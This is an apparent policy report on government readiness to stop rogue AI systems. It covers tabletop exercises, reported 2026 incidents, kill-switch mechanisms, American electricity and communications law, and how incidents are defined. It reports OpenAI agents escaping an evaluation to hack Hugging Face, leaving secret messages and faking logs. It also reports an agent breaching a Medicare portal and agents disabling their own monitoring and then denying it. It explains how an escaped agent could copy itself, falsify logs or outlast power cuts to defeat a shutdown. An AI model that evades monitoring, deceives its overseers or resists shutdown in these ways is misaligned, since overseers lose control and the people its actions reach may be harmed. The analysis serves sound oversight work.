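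Players in a tabletop exercise only talk. When one of them says "isolate the data centre", the game moves on as if somebody had done it, so the exercise cannot show whether the technical measure works. It also cannot show how likely the crisis is. RAND focused on loss of control because the harm could be very large, and acknowledges that it is unclear how it would happen. The players also do not face real deaths, lawyers or angry chief executives, and they can ask for any capability without paying for it. In later runs, RAND plans to give players some of the capabilities they asked for, such as rapid attribution, and see whether they help.

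The facilitators also give players information that responders might never get in a real incident. In Robot Insurgency, the players learn for certain after a week that AI agents are to blame, whereas real investigators might still disagree about the cause a month later.

Rehearsals matter partly because some emergency plans are what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls "fantasy documents". In *Mission Improbable* (1999) he studied plans for cleaning up enormous oil spills, evacuating the area around a nuclear power station and protecting civilians in a nuclear war. The planners had almost no relevant experience but wrote detailed plans, often by treating the unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of a familiar one. Clarke argues that such plans serve mainly to persuade regulators and the public that the danger is under control. Oil companies in Alaska had a plan for a very large spill but could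 not carry it out when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989.

AI emergency plans could easily become what Clarke calls fantasy documents. Nobody has managed an AI emergency, voters want reassurance, and the nearest familiar event is a cyberattack, so officials might well stretch a cyber plan to cover an escaped model. Clarke's objection does not apply to every AI plan, though. A list of telephone numbers can realistically be accurate, and anyone can check it by dialling. Ambitious plans, such as a coordinated shutdown of cloud computing across several countries, are most at risk of becoming fantasies.

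A tabletop exercise may not expose the weakness in a plan that relies on calling the company, because the plan sounds adequate in discussion. Testing it would require someone to place the call at three in the morning and see who answers. Something very similar happened in September 2026, when OpenAI emailed the Australian government.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first big incident to become public was at Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its technology had hacked the company on its own, which OpenAI called "unprecedented" (CBS News, *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*). Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, explains that OpenAI had been evaluating two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The agents escaped the test by working together in a way that OpenAI had not allowed.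 Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

The two companies did the urgent work. Hugging Face contained the agents, and OpenAI eventually established that they were its own. The public authorities had a much smaller part:

- **The FBI** declined to comment two days after the disclosure, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*
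- **California** has the best-known American reporting law, but its officials said the incident did not reach the threshold for a mandatory report.
- **The European Union** did hear from OpenAI, which notified the authorities. EU rules do not require an independent investigation after such a report.
- **Britain** had no formal role. On 4 September a letter from Parliament asked the AI minister what the government had concluded about the incident's implications for British AI safety (UK Parliament's *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

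GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, describes the Californian and European responses. None of these authorities has announced using a legal power over either company, though by July there was nothing left to halt because Hugging Face had already contained the agents.

The incident changed the political debate more than it changed the law. It helped prompt the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress and Governor Newsom's September order in California, but neither had created a new legal duty by early December.

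According to GovAI, limited voluntary investigations of the incident produced concrete lessons about building safer systems but left important questions unanswered. Kara wants independent investigators to examine serious incidents and near misses, including those that happen in training, testing or internal use. He also wants developers to make their agents easier to trace and to preserve specified data. Both measures would help during and after a response.

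An office that requires reports of near misses may receive thousands of trivial ones and overlook an important one. AI agents make mistakes constantly, and developers currently decide which ones count as near misses. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that companies decide how, when and what to report after a breakout.

### The Medicare portal

The second incident happened before the first became public, but nobody outside OpenAI knew about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

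Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it found a weakness in a website of another, Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent read public and non-public files there and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, taken passwords or kept its access.

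OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, at 2.42 am Australian time, OpenAI sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. The agency's cybersecurity staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They began validating the report the following Monday and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

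That makes about 92 days between the breach and the prime minister's office finding out:

| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Nobody had documented the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia, once it had read the email |

These three delays call for different remedies. A reporting law would have shortened only the second. If Australia had given developers 15 days from discovery, as California does for the incidents its law covers, OpenAI would have had to write by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The first and longest delay was a failure of detection, which a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened, and the government itself was responsible for the third.

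The third delay happened because the email, which described a flaw in a server and offered a briefing, looked like an ordinary report from a security researcher. The staff checked whether the flaw was real before alerting their superiors, which is sensible for a routine flaw. But this email concerned an AI developer's agent breaking into a government system, and the inbox had no way of marking that as a different kind of event. The hotline that Wasil and colleagues proposed, with operators who can recognise an AI emergency, could have saved most of the nine days.

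The delay probably did little damage, because the agent had finished long before anyone noticed. But the weakness stayed open all summer, and a human attacker could have found it too. The government also lost some control over the public announcement. In the tabled messages, officials worried that OpenAI might reveal the breach before they were ready.

### What Australia did next

The breach was public by 24 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the government had confirmed the agent reached non-public files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the hack in a speech to the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed with the slow disclosure. *Breached!* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that the agent might have compromised three other government systems.

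The government then acted quickly, using its ordinary authority over its own departments:

- It ordered them to review the security of outdated computer systems urgently, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).
- It began a rapid review, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led with the cyber and AI safety agencies. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the reviewers had to judge whether existing laws, responsibilities and information-sharing were good enough to prepare for and respond to a cyber incident involving AI.

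Parliament questioned the companies. In early October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and described new internal measures to deal with rogue agents (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

On 10 November Albanese released the review's 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. The recommendation on reporting is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This is consistent with EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), which noted that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) treated compulsory reporting as settled. The government does seem to intend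 more than the recommendation requires, as it plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties" at its disposal (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026) and AI safety legislation in 2027. As of early December, Australian law on AI incidents had not changed since June.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one idea under consideration is a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has one for foreign bribery, under which a company can be guilty because it did not take adequate steps to stop someone acting on its behalf from paying bribes. Such an offence is attractive for AI because hacking laws usually require a person who intended the hack, and OpenAI says the Medicare breach was unintentional.

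The offence could also make companies less willing to come forward. OpenAI found the Medicare breach itself and reported it, though slowly. A company that risks prosecution for such an admission would ask its lawyers first, and they might advise it to say as little as possible. GovAI wants governments to try "safe harbor" arrangements instead, which protect companies that report early and candidly. Australia could combine the two by making a prompt report a partial defence, so that a company would face the most serious charge only if it stayed silent.

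Australia's government also published its review's recommendations but not the findings, so other countries cannot learn from them why the warning took nine days to travel upwards. The best public account comes from the emails and text messages, which the minister tabled only after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

### OpenAI's list of cases

The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents were not isolated. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). On 20 October it described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. In ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), the company said the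 cause might be harmless over-persistence but it had no satisfying explanation.

Governments played little part in most of these cases. OpenAI decided what to publish and when, and governments could read it at the same time as everyone else. GovAI similarly says that the public learned about recent incidents in general through independent researchers, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI firms and victims, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

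The list is still valuable, because planners have had almost no record of AI incidents to work from. It is of little use for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. If OpenAI found all 19 cases by searching a billion runs, fewer than one run in 50 million went wrong, but that rate leaves out whatever the search missed, OpenAI chose what to count, and one bad run could matter more than the other 18 together. The list is better evidence of what can happen, which is what possibilistic planners want to know. An agent that turns off its own monitoring, for example, would be a good opening for the next tabletop exercise.

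### Has any government halted a frontier model?

No government has publicly ordered a developer to stop running a frontier model altogether. Two have come close, both using laws written for other purposes.

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, until it had made changes that satisfied the authority, but kept it running elsewhere. The US Commerce Department's export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone.

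Neither order responded to an AI system that had escaped or attacked anyone. The Commerce Department acted on 12 June because of a reported way around a model's safeguards. A week later, OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, and no government knew. The year's strongest official action therefore applied to models that had not broken into anything, even though others had done so and faced no order. This suggests that the information officials receive affects their decisions at least as much as their powers do. It does not show that the export controls were wrong, since officials had been told only about the safeguards problem.

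### Where exercises and incidents agree

The exercises and the incidents differ most in how they begin. RAND's Robot Insurgency opens with 26 people dead and the president's advisers already meeting, so its players start with hard choices. In the Hugging Face and Australian incidents, a company noticed something odd in its records, and the news took a long time to reach anyone who could convene a meeting.

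The RAND exercise and the OpenAI incident also both show that responding depends on working out who is responsible, which takes time. RAND's players could not choose a response until they knew who had attacked, and OpenAI needed several days to recognise its own agents. An outside government would probably have needed longer, because it could not have searched OpenAI's records.

Governments also depend on the companies. In every run of RAND's exercise, players concluded that they could shut systems down only with the help of the firms that made and ran them, and they expected to need the AI developers' expertise. The companies detected and contained the real incidents, and officials relied on the companies' accounts of what had happened. Even with the power to shut systems down, a government would have needed the company to tell it that there was something to shut down.

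People lose a lot of time when they have to find each other during a crisis. Exercise players wanted channels to China and to private companies set up in advance. OpenAI and the Australian government had no such channel, although they were on good terms and both wanted the problem fixed. A warning about an agent inside a government system went to the same inbox as tips from the public, where it sat unread for a day and a half.

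## Whether a shutdown order would stop an AI system

OpenAI's warning reached the Australian government about twelve weeks after the agent had left the Medicare portal. Even if the warning had arrived on the first night and a law had let officials order a shutdown, the order might not have worked. Supporters of shutdown powers mostly assume that such an order would work, while sceptics such as Klaassen and Frazier doubt that lawmakers know what a kill switch would switch off. The answer depends partly on where the system is running, who controls the machines and how quickly it could start up somewhere else.

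### Where people can interrupt an AI system

An AI model needs chips to run on, a building that supplies them with electricity, and a network connection. An AI agent also needs software tools to act on other systems. People can interrupt the system at any of these points. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls them "intervention levels". Each level has at least one "intervention owner", an organisation with the technical control to switch something off, which may not be the company that built the model.

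Each level also allows narrow and broad measures. The table's measures for chips and networks are CSET's examples, and the others apply the same idea.

| Level | Who controls it | Narrow measure | Broad measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Data centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole building |
| Cloud | Cloud provider | Suspend one customer's account | Shut down a whole region |
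| Network | Internet and network companies | Block one internet address | Cut the connections between many addresses |
| Model access | Developer, or another company that serves the model | Block one user | Take the model offline for everyone |
| Software tools | Whoever runs the tools and the systems they connect to | Withdraw one tool from one agent | Cut off every agent |

If a criminal uses a commercial chatbot to plan attacks, the company can block that person's account without affecting other users. But when an agent has escaped without its developer noticing, nobody knows which account to block, and Feldgoise and colleagues say the response may require several broader measures and more coordination. When officials know less about an incident, they have to switch off more unrelated systems to be sure of stopping the right one.

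CSET's guide therefore suggests that officials work out where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked. OpenAI's slowness to recognise its own agents at Hugging Face showed that these questions are hard to answer quickly.

Some companies already sell kill switches for AI agents. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, has developed an "Agent Kill Switch" that targets the resources agents need, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A product like this is useful to a firm whose own agents misbehave, but it would presumably have no effect on an agent that did not depend on the resources it controls.

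### An order that worked within hours

The best evidence that shutdown orders work is the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the department's letter arrived at 5.21 pm on 12 June 2026 and that Anthropic took both models offline for everyone within hours. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, officials had first asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and it had refused. Anthropic says that the weakness was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that officials already knew about. Whoever was right, the order got the models taken offline when the request had not. The order was also easy to reverse. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, a day after Willison (2026) posted the company's notice that the department had lifted the controls.

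This was an easy case, though. Officials knew which company to write to, that company could withdraw the models, and the models did not resist. Customers used them over the internet and never held the weights, so they could not keep using the models without Anthropic.

OpenAI can also act fast once it knows about a problem. It told members of Congress in September that its researchers and security engineers have 30 minutes to check whether an alert is genuine, and that it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases (Goryachev, 2026, *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*). But the 30 minutes start when an alert is raised, and the Medicare breach went undocumented for up to 54 days.

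Anthropic's published figures also suggest that detection is the weaker part. The company tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, with 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. Axios reports that the monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and 20 of them never, so it caught the other 12 only sometimes. The attacks were designed for the test, and monitoring may have improved since.

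### A ladder from monitoring to the power grid

People often suggest pulling the plug if everything else fails. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examined whether American officials could actually do it. Colgan directs the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, which mostly studies energy policy, and the paper covers only models in use at sites in the United States. It sets out six steps that become less precise and more costly:

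1. The developer, or the company using the model, monitors it. The system may hide what it is doing, or nobody may be watching carefully enough.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the system from the network and cancels its passwords and access keys. It may have others that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts the model down. Copies may already be running on machines that the developer does not control.
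4. The data centre operator shuts down the facility. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order to force it would take time.
5. Officials compel internet companies to cut the facility's connections. They would have to reach many private companies, and one missed connection could be enough for the system to get out.
6. The utility or grid operator cuts the electricity. Backup power may keep the facility running, or the agent may be using computers abroad.

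Officials would need the last step only if the others had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons this might happen: the developer refuses to act, it cannot act, the system has turned the developer's tools against the developer, and people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control of the system.

The team points out that these four failures are not independent if the AI system is an adversary, because it could cause several of them by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge. If each had a one in ten chance of happening, to take an invented figure, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000 if they were independent. With an adversary, it could be much closer to one in ten. A plan that relies on many layers of defence therefore protects much better against accidents than against a capable opponent.

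### The agent in the shared data centre

Colgan and colleagues mainly examine what would happen with a moderately capable system running in a place that officials could identify, rather than a threat to civilisation, in which officials might quickly disregard the law. In their scenario, a medium-sized firm licenses a frontier model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, a building that several companies share.

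Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself through the firm's verified billing account, so no complete list of its access exists. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. Meanwhile it gives the firm falsified logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

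A shutdown order to the developer of the original model would achieve nothing, because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines running it. The AI Kill Switch Act would not help either, because the firm running the agent probably earns too little for the bill to cover it and the data centre only rents out space. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

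However, if people learn the truth in time, the data centre's staff could fairly easily disconnect the firm's machines and leave the other tenants alone. Technicians could also unplug the servers in the Washington Examiner's example, in which a rogue AI changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its human controllers. Stopping the system is difficult when the operator refuses or the agent has already moved.

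### Why cutting the power might fail

Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including trouble finding the machines, backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty.

Finding the machines is hard because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. An escaped agent could run at smaller sites than those where companies train frontier models, and these are more numerous and less visible. One remedy would be to collect more information beforehand. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that very large data centres could be required to disclose, when they apply for a grid connection, what kinds of AI system they will run. This would help with the largest sites but would miss an agent running on rented machines in an ordinary data centre.

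Data centres also have batteries and generators to keep them running through power cuts. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. According to Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, used backup power for several days after a substation fire in summer 2025. Officials who cut the grid connection would also have to get the generators switched off, or stop fuel deliveries and wait for the fuel to run out. An adversarial agent could use that time to copy itself.

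Some data centres will barely depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that one analysis firm is tracking 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that are meant to run mainly on on-site power. A small off-grid data centre in Virginia ran on diesel generators when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours in July.

A sudden disconnection could also disrupt power for other electricity users. Grid operators have to keep supply and demand in balance, and they do not expect a customer that uses as much power as a city to stop drawing it without warning. In 2026, more than 3 gigawatts of data centre demand dropped off the grid in Virginia, within seconds according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026). *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) argues that reliability rules need updating. Disconnecting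 one shared building would be manageable, but an order to disconnect many large sites at once could black out homes and hospitals unless grid operators staged it.

### What American law allows now

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States had to stop an AI system tomorrow by cutting its power, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules do not anticipate an industrial site that needs to be disconnected urgently, or a computing facility that could endanger people thousands of miles away.

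The federal government has emergency powers over electricity and used them repeatedly in 2026. Energy Department orders let grid operators move data centres onto backup generation during shortages (Spotlight PA, 2026). Another order in October let a distributor do the same with its largest customers, according to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026). These orders save electricity for other people, but an AI system in the data centre would keep running on the site's generators.

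Officials could try to stretch the law. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) shows that the Trump administration has used powers designed for wars and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. An administration willing to do that might also claim a power to disconnect a data centre. But the coal orders concerned the supply of electricity, while a shutdown order would concern what a customer was doing with it, so the data centre's lawyers would have a good argument that the law did not authorise the order.

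Grid operators and states have the same difficulty. PJM, the biggest American grid operator, said in August that it had no authority to curtail power to data centres and would need others to cooperate, according to a Reuters report quoted by Slashdot. In October federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centres bear more responsibility during shortages (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*). Texas passed a law in 2025 under which its utility regulator would decide when and how to cut power to data centres, according to The Spokesman-Review. This is the closest thing to an existing power to shut down an AI system, but it is meant for grid emergencies, not AI incidents.

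Cutting the network connection has a different legal basis. Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close or take over communications facilities in a war or national emergency. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) criticises the Act for defining neither term in a way that would restrain a president. This makes the power easy to invoke and should worry sceptics. The section's scope is less clear because its wording dates from the age of radio and refers to stations and devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes that the section has long featured in arguments over an internet kill switch. Colgan and colleagues regard the legal powers to compel a network disconnection as ill-suited, untested or both.

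Broader economic powers are also available. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), by the legal research institute LawAI, listed the Defense Production Act, export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the most promising for overseeing AI, and Section 706 among the less promising. It considered oversight in general, which is slower work than stopping an escaped agent. The Defense Production Act is mainly a way to make companies supply things. LawAI noted in a later commentary that the Act does not clearly allow officials to demand a product that a company does not already make, and that courts are sceptical when agencies claim vast powers from ambiguous wording. An order to stop supplying something would probably be even harder to justify under the Act.

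Export controls have worked fastest in practice, because the department can impose them on a single company by letter without advance notice. But Rozenshtein thinks it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export, and the June order, which lasted only 18 days, did not settle the question. In January, the House passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access.

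Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route if companies will not act voluntarily. They worry about the delay, and Heatmap News reports that an agent might copy itself while officials were still getting the power disconnected. The courts might be quicker than this suggests, because federal judges can approve search warrants by telephone. If investigators knew the address and had evidence of a crime, they could perhaps seize the machines the same day. However, a judge might reasonably ask what crime had been committed if an agent acted on its own, since no person may have intended the hack. Prosecutors should prepare an answer in advance.

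### The race between the order and the copy

Colgan and colleagues admit that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. This gives a simple condition for success:

detection time + decision time + time to carry out the order < time the system needs to set up a working copy elsewhere

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people take two days to notice an AI agent, six hours to decide to shut it down and six hours to switch it off, for a total of 60 hours. A shutdown order works if the agent needs a week to find new machines and start running on them, but fails if it needs only a day. Even a law that cut the decision time to zero would not prevent that failure, because detection alone takes two days. Shutdown laws mainly shorten the decision, so they make the difference only when detection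 is already fast.

Copies abroad make the condition harder to meet, but some American legal powers extend overseas. An article in Lawfare distinguishes two such powers over foreign users of American technology. The government can use sanctions or export controls to cut off the access or updates that a system needs, and it can make an American provider hand over data held abroad. If an agent were running on an American cloud company's machines in Ireland, officials in Washington might therefore get the company to hand over evidence and act against the agent. They would have no such power over an Irish company's machines and would have to ask the Irish government.

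The remaining options for stopping a system that had spread around the world are drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools that would hunt down the rogue system. The first two would greatly harm the people they were meant to protect.

### Models that anyone can download

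A shutdown order would be less effective against an open-weight model, because people have already legally copied it to computers that nobody has listed. An order to the developer could stop new downloads from its own website and little else. The existing copies would keep working without the developer's permission, servers or updates.

Some of these models are small enough to run on a personal computer. In November 2026, Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a laptop. No government will find every such laptop. However, a model of that size is well behind the frontier, and the largest open-weight models still need expensive servers, which are mostly in data centres. Officials could therefore stop a copy that was doing harm if they found it, even though they could not withdraw the model. This protection will weaken as people find ways to run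 capable models on cheaper machines.

Controls on chips and data centres could work on an open-weight model because they do not depend on its developer. *AI Kill Switches* mentions disconnecting the chips, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill switches for chips, limits on the connections between them and monitoring of what data centres run. These controls would have to be in place before the emergency, and they would not cover chips that companies had already sold without them.

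### Which orders would probably work

The table assumes that officials have the necessary legal power and have found out about the problem.

| Case | Would an order stop it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model that only its developer serves | Probably, within hours | The developer controls access, as in June 2026 |
| An agent at one known site, with a willing operator | Probably | Staff can disconnect the machines |
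| An agent at one known site, with an unwilling operator | Perhaps | Officials need a court order, and backup power defeats a grid cut-off |
| Copies across several American cloud companies | Partly | Every company has to find its copies, and one miss may be enough |
| Copies on machines that foreign companies own | Not without foreign help | The order has no force there |
| An open-weight model | No, although officials could stop individual copies | Nobody can recall the weights |

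The case for shutdown powers is stronger than sceptics might expect. An order would probably work on most of today's leading commercial models, which companies serve from their own or rented machines, including in emergencies caused by people misusing those models. A partial shutdown can also help, since stopping an agent's copies in American data centres might give hospitals time to repair their defences.

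But the sceptics are right about the emergency cited most often in arguments for a kill switch, in which a capable system has escaped, hidden and copied itself. A shutdown order is least reliable in that case, and the broad measures that might make up for missing information do the most damage.

### Tests that would settle more of this

Most of the uncertainty about shutdown orders concerns things that people could measure directly, with real equipment instead of a tabletop exercise.

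The easiest test is to telephone a developer without warning, ask it to take one model out of service in a test environment, and time the removal. A fuller test would include the cloud companies that serve the same model, because the developer may not know how long they take. Data centre operators could practise disconnecting one customer's machines while keeping neighbouring machines running. They could also cut grid power to a test hall during planned maintenance and see how long it takes to stop the backup generators too. Grid operators can already reach data centres quickly. In early July, PJM warned them to be ready to switch to backup power within 15 minutes, although Spotlight PA reports that PJM never had to give the instruction.

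Responders' ability to detect escaped agents needs a harder test. A trusted team could hide a harmless agent in rented accounts at several cloud companies, give it a few days to make copies, then ask responders to find them all. As a precedent, the research group METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Axios. If responders found every copy within hours, the sceptics' doubts about escaped agents would look much weaker. If they still missed copies after a week, a legal power to act faster would help little until detection improved.

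Justice Department lawyers could also rehearse by drafting the warrant application for Colgan and colleagues' shared data centre now and having former judges question it. This would take a few days' work and might show whether officials need a new law for such a case or only a better-prepared request.

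## Who should decide, and on what trigger

Even a well-rehearsed shutdown needs a rule for when to start it and an official with the authority to apply that rule. The rule is hard to write. If the trigger is too sensitive, officials will halt harmless systems, and companies and the public will stop taking their orders seriously. If it is not sensitive enough, officials will act after the harm is done.

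*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of acting too late. OpenAI closed a user's account for violent activity but did not alert the police, because the activity did not meet the company's threshold for a credible, imminent risk. The user later carried out the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. A lower threshold might have saved lives, but the police would probably also have received many reports about people who never hurt anyone.

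Choosing when to halt an AI system is awkward. Suppose, hypothetically, that a two-day halt costs $50 million and prevents a catastrophe that would cost $10 billion. On average, the halt is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5% ($50 million divided by $10 billion). But at that chance, 199 of every 200 halted systems would have been harmless. Few governments could keep issuing such orders, even if each one was reasonable. And since nobody can state the chance of an AI catastrophe, legislators usually define a trigger as an observable event.

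### What counts under the Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would allow a shutdown order only after a "covered incident". In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, any of four events qualifies if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The four events are:

- **Interference with a shutdown:** someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
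- **Unintended harm:** the system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- **Concealment:** the system hides an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms for monitoring it or shutting it down.
- **Loss of control:** the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, undermining monitoring and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

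The definition sets a minimum size only for unintended harm. The case in which OpenAI agents weakened the company's safety monitoring would probably meet the definition, even if the cause was harmless. The main protection against overreaction is that the Secretary of Homeland Security may order only action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

The definition also leaves out the theft of a model's weights by a spy, although it includes a system obtaining its own weights. If a foreign state stole a model, as in one of Wasil and colleagues' scenarios, the Secretary would have to wait until the model did something on the list.

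### How California and China define an incident

The definition in California's SB 53 is mostly stricter than the federal bill's, because every event except deception counts only if it causes harm. This is surprising, because SB 53 uses its definition to trigger a report, which burdens a company far less than a shutdown.

One of those events is a "catastrophic risk" that materializes. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have either given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

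China's 2025 guidelines for generative AI give officials four severity levels rather than a yes-or-no test. This makes it easier to match the response to the event, though somebody still has to choose the level while the facts are unclear. According to Zhang and colleagues, China's AI Safety Governance Framework also proposes grading risks by how intelligent a system is, where people use it and at what scale. Officials could do this grading before an incident.

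Neither American text provides for regular review of its trigger, the definition of an incident. The Kill Switch Act would require annual updates of which companies and systems it covers, and SB 53 requires an annual review of what counts as a frontier model or developer. But the definition of an incident is the part most likely to go out of date, because it depends on how AI systems misbehave.

### Would the Hugging Face incident have counted?

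The break-in at Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing its models on a benchmark of cyber abilities. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals "for evaluation purposes", according to a statement quoted by Common Dreams. The agents found a software flaw and used it to reach the internet. Mission Local reports that they left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the evaluation (Fortune, 2026).

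OpenAI could reasonably argue that this was not a covered incident. A benchmark is structured testing in the ordinary sense, and agents trying to cheat on it were still taking the test. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a "controlled environment", but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a test might still count as structured after the agents got out. OpenAI could add that it had set the goal of a high score and that only the method was unintended. Another, more practical argument is that companies may run fewer dangerous tests if any surprise could lead to a shutdown order.

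The government could reply that what matters under the bill is where the incident occurred, not where it began. The break-in occurred on the machines of a company that had not agreed to take part in any test. The government could add that courts often read general words in light of the specific words beside them, so "other structured testing" should also mean testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. As for the goal, several of the bill's examples of loss of control, such as undermining monitoring, describe methods rather than goals.

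The government's reading is stronger for the break-in, because otherwise the bill would exempt one of the most likely ways for a loss of control to begin. It is weaker for the faked logs, which the agents may have produced inside the test. A company facing a shutdown order would contest the reading in both cases. Legislators could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill under which a test ends when a system acts on a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part.

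SB 53 is more precise about tests, excusing deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's benchmark measured hacking, so that exception probably would not cover faked logs. The law also requires that the deception show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is harder to judge. California officials thought the law did not require a report, but LawAI, which also examined New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, thinks the answer is "far from clear". OpenAI has since called for a stronger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

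### Acting before an incident has occurred

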